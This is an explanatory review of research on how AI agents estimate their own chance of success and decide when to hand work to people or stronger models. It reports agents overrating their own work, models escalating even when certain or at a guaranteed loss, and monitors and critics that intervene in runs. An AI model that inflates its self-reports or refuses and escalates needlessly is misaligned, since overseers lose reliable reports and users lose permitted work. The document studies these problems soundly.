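An agent that gives roughly the same estimate for every job can also look accurate by luck. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents how long programming jobs would take. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about 90 minutes, whatever the job. Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts seemed reasonable. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were typically four times too long.

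### Newer models

The models in the February study are out of date. Later measurements show smaller errors in some cases and an error in the opposite direction in one case.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. Part of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from its higher success rate. It solved 73% of the tasks on the easier benchmark, so its average prediction there could not have been more than 27 points too high.

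Its predictions were also less informative than the small gap suggests. On the easier benchmark, their Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and result, so lower is better) was 0.21. Predicting 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or less. On one task from the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

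In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs and then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to the results. Of the two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too high, with scores in the mid-90s for several runs that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low, including scores of 86 for two runs that earned 99.5 and 96.7. But when both newer models did badly at rebuilding the same large program, they each estimated about 70, and the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

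These ratings describe how much of the work was right, not the probability of success. The newer pair also answered a differently worded question in a separate turn. Even so, applying a correction that takes 20 points off Opus 4.8's ratings to Opus 5 would leave Opus 5's ratings more than 30 points too low. A designer therefore needs new outcome data whenever the model changes, and possibly when the prompt does.

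Underconfidence also lowers the payoff. If the folder agent is right 95% of the time but estimates 80%, it asks and gets 7.5, when acting without asking would have earned 9 on average. The loss is again 1.5, and someone has also had to answer a question that the agent could have settled.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a narrower measure, how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test lets models decline to answer. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 50% means it got 20 wrong and declined 20. In September the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Among older models, it was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

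Models differ greatly in how readily they admit ignorance, and the rate can change sharply between versions. A low rate doesn't prove that a model judges itself well, because a model can achieve one by declining too often. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Why a long run is harder to judge than an answer

When a model answers a factual question, the outcome depends mostly on what it learned in training, and the whole answer is available for checking. The outcome of a long agent run also depends on files the agent has not opened yet, what its tools return, and choices it will make many steps later.

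Small errors in judging each step can add up to a large error in judging the whole run. If a run needs 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of going right, the run succeeds 61% of the time. If the chance per step is 97%, it succeeds only 22% of the time. A model that misjudges a typical step by two percentage points could thus misjudge the run by 39. Real agents do better because they repair some of their mistakes, but a forecast then has to account for those repairs.

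It may not be clear whether a given step is right. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a long task can have many valid solutions, so several actions may be correct at the same point. Hathidara therefore judges confidence at each step by whether the whole run succeeds.

Chance also has a large effect on whether an agent succeeds, even for the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five attempts for 15 of them. So each model's success varied from one attempt to the next on most of the tasks it could solve.

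An agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task, which limits any estimate made before the work starts. If an agent succeeds in three out of five attempts, the best possible forecast is 60% for every attempt, including the two that fail. Distinguishing the successes from the failures requires evidence from the run itself. In the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during runs, agents mostly used this evidence poorly.

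A score can also seem to predict outcomes when it only tracks the length of the run. In Hathidara's household simulation, about 20% of runs succeeded, but those runs contained only 6% of all steps because failing runs were longer. A formula that lowered its score at every step, regardless of what the agent did, ranked steps better than the agent's stated confidence did. Over the first three steps, the formula's AUROC fell to 0.5, which is chance level. An advertised confidence score for agents is therefore worth checking on the early steps of a run and on different attempts at the same task.

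### Training a model to assess itself

Kaddour and colleagues used only prompts, and training can work better. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before starting a question, whether to attempt it or delegate it to a stronger system. They first tried prompting on 490 mathematics questions. Every model, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to attempt more questions than it answered correctly, and some hardly ever delegated.

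Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every training question five times. A mathematics question was labelled solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The model then practised writing a short analysis followed by a decision on whether to solve the question itself. It received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same question, so a model that always decides to solve learns nothing from it. They therefore started training their Qwen3 models with questions on which sampled responses disagreed. Without this step, an 8-billion-parameter model decided to solve 484 of the 490 test questions itself.

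They scored the decisions to solve or delegate with macro-F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken choices, gives the two kinds of choice equal weight, and equals 1 when every decision is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. All six models they trained improved in both subjects.

The cost in ability depended on the training method:

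| Training method | Mathematics ability kept | Science ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100.8% | 102.0% |
| Imitation of the correct label alone | 33.7% | 19.9% |

When training examples also included written reasons for the label, imitation preserved 83–91% of ability on average. A loss of ability also makes the model's self-assessment less accurate, because the model learns which questions it could solve before it was trained, and it can no longer solve some of them.

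Some of the skill transferred to new subjects. Two models trained on science judged mathematics questions almost as well as models trained on mathematics (0.79 and 0.78, against 0.80 for both). Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker, and the larger model scored only 0.51. On 722 Python problems, which neither model had trained on, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63, with no loss of coding ability.

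The models also appear to have learned something about their own abilities, beyond which problems are hard in general. Yang and colleagues compared the coding decisions with the success rates of the model itself and of an unrelated model. After controlling for the unrelated model's success rates, the decisions still correlated with the model's own at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own success rates, the correlation with the unrelated model's was only 0.04 to 0.09. This self-knowledge is modest but useful. When a much larger model took over the mathematics questions that the 4-billion-parameter model declined, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of questions was handed over at random.

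These experiments used single questions and models with at most 14 billion parameters. The mathematics label is also generous, because it requires only one success in five attempts. A model that is right on 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of meeting that standard, so it will often learn to attempt such questions itself. That makes sense when it can try again, but an agent can delete the exports only once. However, Yang and colleagues checked the trained decisions against single attempts and found that they remained useful.

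Hathidara applied a similar idea to whole runs, training a 7-billion-parameter model on text-based household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its confidence c that the run would eventually succeed. With Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of the reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the average value of this reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its actual chance of success, p. An agent with a 30% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.79 if it states 30% and 0.43 if it states 90%, so the training favours accurate estimates.

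Training reduced the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual frequency of success from 0.42 to below 0.12, while the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks. Much of this improvement came from lower confidence overall, which fell on average from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because the agent recognised earlier which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, training did not reliably help the agent tell them apart. In a second simulation, training did help with this in the first few steps, but the effect disappeared over the full run.

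An agent's estimate of its own chance of success is more useful for choosing which jobs to give it than for deciding when to interrupt a job. Even a good estimate would not be enough to decide when the agent should hand over to a person, because that also depends on what the person can add.

### Internal signals and repeated attempts

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tests a classifier that predicts success from a model's internal states instead of its stated confidence. Across three small coding models and three kinds of task, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a calibrated score based only on output-token probabilities. So the internal states contain information about success that the output probabilities don't contain.

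These runs lasted at most ten turns, so the results may not carry over to longer work. Each model attempted each task only once, so the test cannot show whether the classifier recognises failing attempts or just difficult tasks. The classifier also needs the whole run, so it can only score work that is already finished. A designer could use the score to decide which finished jobs a person should review, but not to prevent a deletion during the run.

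Repeated sampling, in which the agent answers the same question several times, needs no access to the model's internals. Disagreement among the answers is a sign of uncertainty. On mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues found that agreement among five answers was nearly as good a guide as their trained 4-billion-parameter model, with a macro-F1 of 0.78 against 0.80. However, the trained model needed far less computation because it decided before attempting an answer.

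For agents, the equivalent is to run the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment. Suvarna and colleagues had GLM-5.2 score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, to test whether it could pick out a successful one. On the easier benchmark, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 42% of the time and GLM-5.2's choice succeeded 65% of the time. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 85%. This is stronger evidence that a model can tell good attempts from bad ones than Kaddour and colleagues or Hathidara found. One likely reason is that the record of a command-line run includes error messages and test results, whereas Kaddour's reviewers saw only the patch and the code and could not run anything.

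The small model was much worse at this. On one task it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, but only one was. Before starting, it had estimated an 18% chance of success, which was much closer to its actual success rate.

In the shared folder, the harness could run the clean-up several times on copies and compare the results before touching the originals. That would help with random slips, such as a command that deletes the wrong directory in one run out of five, but not if every run lacked the same fact, such as that a colleague still needs the exports. Using different models may not solve this either. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted, before the work began, whether each task would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

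## Why a good failure estimate does not settle when to hand over

Even an accurate estimate of an agent's chance of being right does not measure how much a helper could add, yet many current designs hand over based on that estimate alone. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), for example, an agent escalates to a stronger model based on a running estimate of how likely it is to end up correct.

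### The threshold rule and its hidden assumption

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the usual rule from two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is the person's time. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

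If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The threshold rises to 98% if an error is 50 times as bad.

In the folder example, the penalty is 20 for an error and averages 2.5 for waiting, so the threshold is 1 − 2.5/20 = 87.5%, as in the classical calculation. Both the example and the threshold rule assume that the person is always right. The rule includes a penalty for the person's time but none for the person's mistakes.

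If the person is right with probability q, asking costs their time plus (1 − q) times the cost of an error. The corrected rule is to ask when

p < q − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If the person is right 90% of the time and an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold for acting alone falls from 75% to 65%. In the folder example it falls from 87.5% to 77.5%, which reverses the decision even though the agent is still right 80% of the time. Acting alone has an expected value of 6 and asking now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2.5 = 5.5, so the agent should act alone.

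If the person is equally reliable on every question, a designer can simply lower the threshold. But suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right about each of two subfolders. The person created the files in the first and is right about them 95% of the time. A former colleague left the files in the second, and the person is no better than the agent at judging those. The agent should ask about the first subfolder, where the threshold is 82.5%, but not about the second, where it is 47.5%. No single confidence threshold can produce both decisions, because the agent's confidence is the same in each case.

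Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for deferring from one classifier to another is to defer when the second's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for deferring. A threshold on the first classifier's confidence does just as well if the second has a constant error rate. It can do badly if the second is a specialist, or if some cases are so noisy that neither classifier can beat chance. The first classifier's confidence is low in those noisy cases, so the threshold rule defers them even though the second classifier does no better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) similarly shows that a perfectly calibrated estimate of a person's chance of being right, case by case, yields the best rule for delegating to them.

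### The thresholds that models already have

Unless a designer adds an explicit rule, an agent's threshold for handing over is a by-product of its training. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would keep their hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

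DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju included an accuracy signal in most prompts to separate the threshold from the model's confidence. One such signal was a statement that lenders had approved 91% of past applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a line relating each model's escalation rate to the accuracy in the signal, and defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

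| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Model size does not explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than its smaller version.

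These prompts did not say how bad an error is compared with asking, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% is appropriate when an error is about twice as bad as asking, and 91% when it is about 11 times as bad. A team that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would therefore be treating errors as about five times as serious as before, without anyone having decided to.

Stating the costs helped most when the models were also allowed to reason. The next table shows how often two models made the choice the threshold rule prescribes when an error costs four times as much as asking.

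| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The fine-tuned model chose correctly every time in almost all tests, including those on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

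Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%, and even that overstates how well it decided. The model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the arithmetic to it. The tests used cost ratios from 2 to 50. Any number in the invented range leads the model to act at a ratio of 2, where the threshold is 50%, and to ask at ratios of 8 or more, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the details of the case matter, and there the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught it the calculation, but it still needed someone to supply the accuracy.

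The scoring also counted every escalation as giving the right answer. This is reasonable when someone is asked which film they prefer, but less so when a colleague has to judge whether anyone still needs a folder of exported files.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) also varied the expert's reliability. It tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one nothing, whether the model answered or asked the expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy, a fixed fee and a waiting cost. To maximise its expected score, a model should ask when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the fee and waiting cost, which is the corrected rule from above.

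At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model always scores better by answering than by asking. If it asks, it ends with at most −0.5 points even when the expert is correct, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0. The folder agent faces the same ratio when the person is out of the office, because the average penalty for waiting is then 30 and the penalty for an error is 20. Yet at the 1.5-point penalty, the seven models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a broader test of 46 models at the same penalty, 16 asked more than half the time.

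All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but the expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, their rate of asking changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points, whereas the rule implies an increase of 42 to 72 points.

Given the accuracies and the cost, the seven models chose the better action on only 58.5–69.0% of trials, in a test where always asking would have scored 50%. Difficulty comparing numbers does not explain this, since all seven could identify the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose the better action on 83.4–99.7% of trials. Supplying these scores is not a safe fix for real questions, however, because in a further test with three of the models, a table of expected scores lowered the accuracy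 of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points under the original wording.

Doing the comparison outside the model worked better. In another task, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. You et al. kept all the answers fixed and used an external rule to choose between each model's answer and Qwen3-32B's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose.

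A simpler version of the rule, which used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, did equally well. The confidence estimates therefore added nothing to the gain, which came from accounting for the costs and the expert's accuracy. The test's design partly explains this, because the stated costs alone settled the choice in several conditions. Still, the result suggests that a designer should get the averages right before working on better estimates for individual cases.

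Fine-tuning also reduced the loss from poor choices by 59–87% on held-out questions. But the three models that You and colleagues trained became less consistent. They more often chose differently in situations where asking had the same expected score and only the mix of accuracy and costs differed.

### When stepping in does harm

For a quiz question, the agent's chance of failure and the helper's accuracy and price are enough to decide whether to hand over. In a long task, help arrives partway through, and its effect depends on what the agent has already done. The decision then requires comparing the intervention value, which is the expected result if someone or something else steps in now, with the expected result if the agent continues.

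Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that a good failure estimate can still fail to produce a useful intervention. They trained a small model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94, far above most of the self-estimates in the previous section. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context.

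On a question-answering benchmark, this cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With a calibrated critic the result was 38.5%. The same treatment left another model, GLM-4.7, at 70% in the best case. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate, d, is the share of successful runs that it ruins. If f is the failure rate without intervention, then

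change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

and intervening helps only if f is greater than d ÷ (r + d).

They applied this to ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In a pilot, an agent running on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so it should help only if the failure rate is above 82%. The formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points, but the largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

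The same formula applies to human reviewers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in AI ratings of teaching videos, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose the experts fixed every error they caught and made wrong every correct rating they objected to. Their review would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.44) = about 19% of the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time, review would raise accuracy to 80.8%, and it would also take up the experts' time.

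The response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop coding runs that seemed likely to fail, then had the same model start again. The agent solved 66.6% of the tasks without intervention and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch, so the alarms barely helped. With the same alarms, it solved 71.8% when the new run could inspect and reuse the stopped run's edits.

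### Training a controller on intervention value

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured what a controller loses by relying on a failure estimate. Their controllers could let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger decision-maker, or stop. Success was worth 1 and failure −1, a handover cost 0.05, each further step cost 0.01, and stopping was worth 0. Here are two invented states under that scoring, in both of which the agent is sure to fail if it continues:

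| | Continue | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: a helper can still rescue the task | −1.10 | 0.89 | 0 |
| State B: an earlier mistake has made the task impossible | −1.10 | −1.15 | 0 |

Both states get the same failure score. If they are equally common, a controller using this score does best by stopping every time, for an average of 0. A controller that can tell them apart hands over in state A and stops in state B, for an average of about 0.45. Recalibration can't close this gap, because it changes the score for both states to the same new value.

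Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs by two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to find out which real states resemble A and which resemble B. They rebuilt each run up to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and carried out each alternative from there. The stronger decision-maker was the simulation's built-in expert planner. Regret is the value of the best alternative minus the value of the one the controller chose, so lower is better.

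They then trained simple predictors on the results. Every predictor used the same learning method and the same 26 features of the run so far. The predictors in the first five rows of the table also used the same procedure for turning a prediction into a decision, so they differed only in their training target.

| What the predictor learned to estimate | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
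| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether handing over would succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of handing over minus value of continuing | 0.152 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Both values, kept separate | 0.069 |

The large drop is between the targets that concern only the agent and those that involve the helper. The difference between the value of handing over and the value of continuing does slightly worse than the value of handing over by itself, because the difference doesn't indicate when to give up. Handing over may be better than continuing even when both are worse than giving up.

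The failure score predicted failure reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and good calibration. But among states with a score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and stopping was best in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed across the whole range. In a separate analysis of the agents' own stated confidence, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318.

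Zhang and colleagues then tested the controllers on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 in place of the expert planner.

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Hand over on a high failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Controller trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Stop at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

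The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over less often and succeeded more often than the failure-based one. The helper itself often failed, completing only 40% of the tasks when it received all of them.

In the last row, a policy that gives up immediately does almost as well as the best controller, because the penalty for a failure is as large as the reward for a success. The result is good evidence that one way of training a controller is better than another, but it is a weak case for deploying either in this setting. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to stop.

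The effect was much smaller elsewhere. In a simulation of science experiments, using intervention outcomes reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. The reduction was only 0.029 on mathematics questions and 0.019 on questions that require several documents, and the latter is not statistically significant. The help in those two tasks was weak because the same model worked out its answer again with a tool. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this help with an answer that was always correct, the advantage in mathematics grew to 0.127. But they point out that with perfect help, which the simple threshold rule assumes, a controller needs only an accurate failure probability, so this larger gain must reflect better estimation.

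### Finding out what would have happened

Comparing the agent with the person is an older idea than using a confidence threshold. The calculation by Scerri and colleagues reduces to such a threshold if the person is always right and asking always has the same downside. The theory and the experiments both favour the full comparison, at least where the value of help varies from case to case.

The classical equation needs data that ordinary logs lack, because they record only the result of the action the agent took. If the agent deleted the exports, nobody learns what the person would have answered. The office assistant's designers filled this gap with their own estimates, including the assumption that users were always right. So although the equation was sounder than the current thresholds, its figures for the person were not.

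Replay can supply the missing outcomes if a program can restore the environment exactly. It roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data in Zhang and colleagues' household simulation, though in a related test a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the benefit. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses replay to diagnose agents' failures, checks the restoration by re-executing every recorded action and confirming that each observation matches byte for byte. It also replays the agent's original action as a placebo, since a fresh attempt may succeed by luck. A harness can run this kind of test on a copy of a shared folder, but not on actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

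People's responses are even harder to replay, because someone who has answered a question about the exports now knows the answer. Simulated users are a doubtful substitute. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. That is about as large as the improvement from 37% to 45% in the test with GPT-5.4.

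The alternative is to learn during real use. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, consider an agent that should ask for help as rarely as possible while missing only a small share of the cases in which help would have improved its output. They prove that the best rule is to ask when the value of support, meaning the probability that help would materially improve the output, is above a threshold. The agent only learns whether help is useful by asking, so it must sometimes ask when it expects no benefit. Their algorithm always asks when the estimated value is above the threshold, and asks with a small fixed probability when it is below. If that probability is 10%, each useful answer found this way counts as ten.

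In tests on four tasks with three models, the versions that learned from text representations of each case asked for help less often than the models did when left to decide, without missing more useful help. The help came from datasets, database queries and a stronger model, so extra questions were less of a burden than they would be if people had to answer them. Kiyani and colleagues' formal guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, which makes it conservative. With random asking at 10%, it takes about 35,000 cases in which help would have been useful to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the rate of missed help is within ten percentage points of the target.

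Vasudev and colleagues propose a small pilot that is easier to run, in which a team tries 50 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate the recovery and disruption rates. The pilot can help the team avoid a harmful intervention, but it gives only rough averages. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes about five of 50 tasks, so the pilot offers only about five chances to observe a disruption.

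Data on single decisions is easier to collect, because in Kiyani and colleagues' setup the agent normally produces its own output before deciding whether to ask. If the folder agent writes down "delete" and then asks, a team can compare that output with the reply to see whether asking changed the decision, and later events may show who was right. The team could keep separate records for files the person created and files someone else left behind. It would then have two averages instead of one threshold, which is enough to distinguish the two subfolders where the agent is equally confident.

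## Modelling the person who is asked

Recording whether a person's replies change the agent's choices would help a team estimate how much that person's judgement adds. The classical calculation also requires a prediction of when the reply will come.

Scerri and colleagues put average reply times at five minutes at a workstation and an hour by handheld device, and estimated that users took two days to answer a request to give a presentation. The office assistant used a person's location, tracked with sensors such as GPS devices, to estimate availability, and its planner allowed for the chance that the user would move before replying. The planner treated every reply as correct, so if a user delayed a meeting by 15 minutes, it assumed the user would be on time for the new start.

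### Silence as evidence of absence

A constant reply rate is plausible for someone who is certainly at their desk, but an agent rarely knows that the person is there. Suppose the folder agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the person is at their desk, in which case they take five minutes to reply on average. If they are away, they will not reply. As before, the agent's decision is worth 6, the person's is worth 10, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5.

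At the start, the odds that the person is there are 9 to 1. Someone who is away is certain to stay silent, whereas someone at the desk stays silent for t minutes with probability exp(−t/5). Silence is therefore more likely if the person is away, which makes it evidence of absence. After t silent minutes, the odds that the person is there have fallen to

9 × exp(−t/5) to 1

Let b be the probability that corresponds to these odds. Another minute of waiting brings an answer with a probability of about 0.2 × b, and an answer improves the decision by 4, so the expected gain is 0.8 × b. The agent should keep waiting while this exceeds 0.5, which means while b is above 62.5%, or odds of 5 to 3. It should therefore act when

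9 × exp(−t/5) = 5/3, which gives t = 5 × ln(5.4) ≈ 8.4 minutes

| Minutes of silence | Chance that the person is at the desk | Expected gain from another minute | Loss from another minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 8.4 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 31% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This strategy is worth 6.7, compared with 6 for acting at once. Waiting without a limit would carry a 10% chance of losses that never stop. The wait reaches the limit in about 27% of cases. Even then, the person is probably at the desk, but the chance of an answer in the next minute no longer makes up for the delay.

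The right time limit depends heavily on the agent's initial estimate of the probability that the person is there. It is 12.2 minutes at 95% and 1.7 minutes at 70%. Below 62.5%, the agent should not ask at all. A five-minute limit, like the one in the early office assistant, is right only at about 82%. A harness therefore needs some substitute for the assistant's location sensors, such as a check for recent typing on the computer.

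Some runs have no person to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a script starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode, recent versions deny any tool call that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance, for example with a rule. Not waiting makes sense, since the response probability is zero. But in the classical models the agent would take back control and decide, whereas here the call is denied. Denial is safer when the call would delete something, but it can stall a job that depends on the blocked step.

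### Several questions for one person

The equations treat each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user given many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly, but they leave this problem to future work.

Suppose two folder agents question the same person at the same moment. The person is at the desk and answers one question at a time, taking five minutes on average. The agent whose question is answered second waits ten minutes on average, so asking is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to it, and it should act alone. If only one agent had asked, it would have been right to do so.

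However, this assumes that the person spends the five minutes working out the answer. If most of that time passes before they look at the screen, they can answer both questions when they look, and the second adds very little delay. A single reply-time distribution does not separate the time before the person looks from the time they spend deciding. The office assistant's figures combined the two, since the two days for a presentation request included the time users took to decide whether they wanted to present.

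People now commonly supervise several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for this work, based on interviews with 14 people. The interface helps developers plan parallel sessions, keep them separate, record and monitor their progress, and decide which needs attention first. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used it completed more tickets, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them.

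The interface did not improve participants' control over the agents. They knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a better interface can raise the response probability without improving the person's decisions. It may make those decisions worse if people become less familiar with the work.

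### What people do when they supervise an agent

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but not for the tool calls they sampled from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying data by hand.

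As people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. Some of the change may have other causes. At the time, users had to change a default setting to avoid manual approval, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

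The study also compared the most common reasons the agent stopped with the reasons people interrupted it, using 500,000 cases of each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
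| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help so far | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access that it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved or confirmed | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only the 11% of stops made to seek approval clearly resemble the question in the folder example, where the agent has a decision ready and must choose whether to hand it over. When it stops because it lacks a password, for instance, it cannot proceed however good its judgement is.

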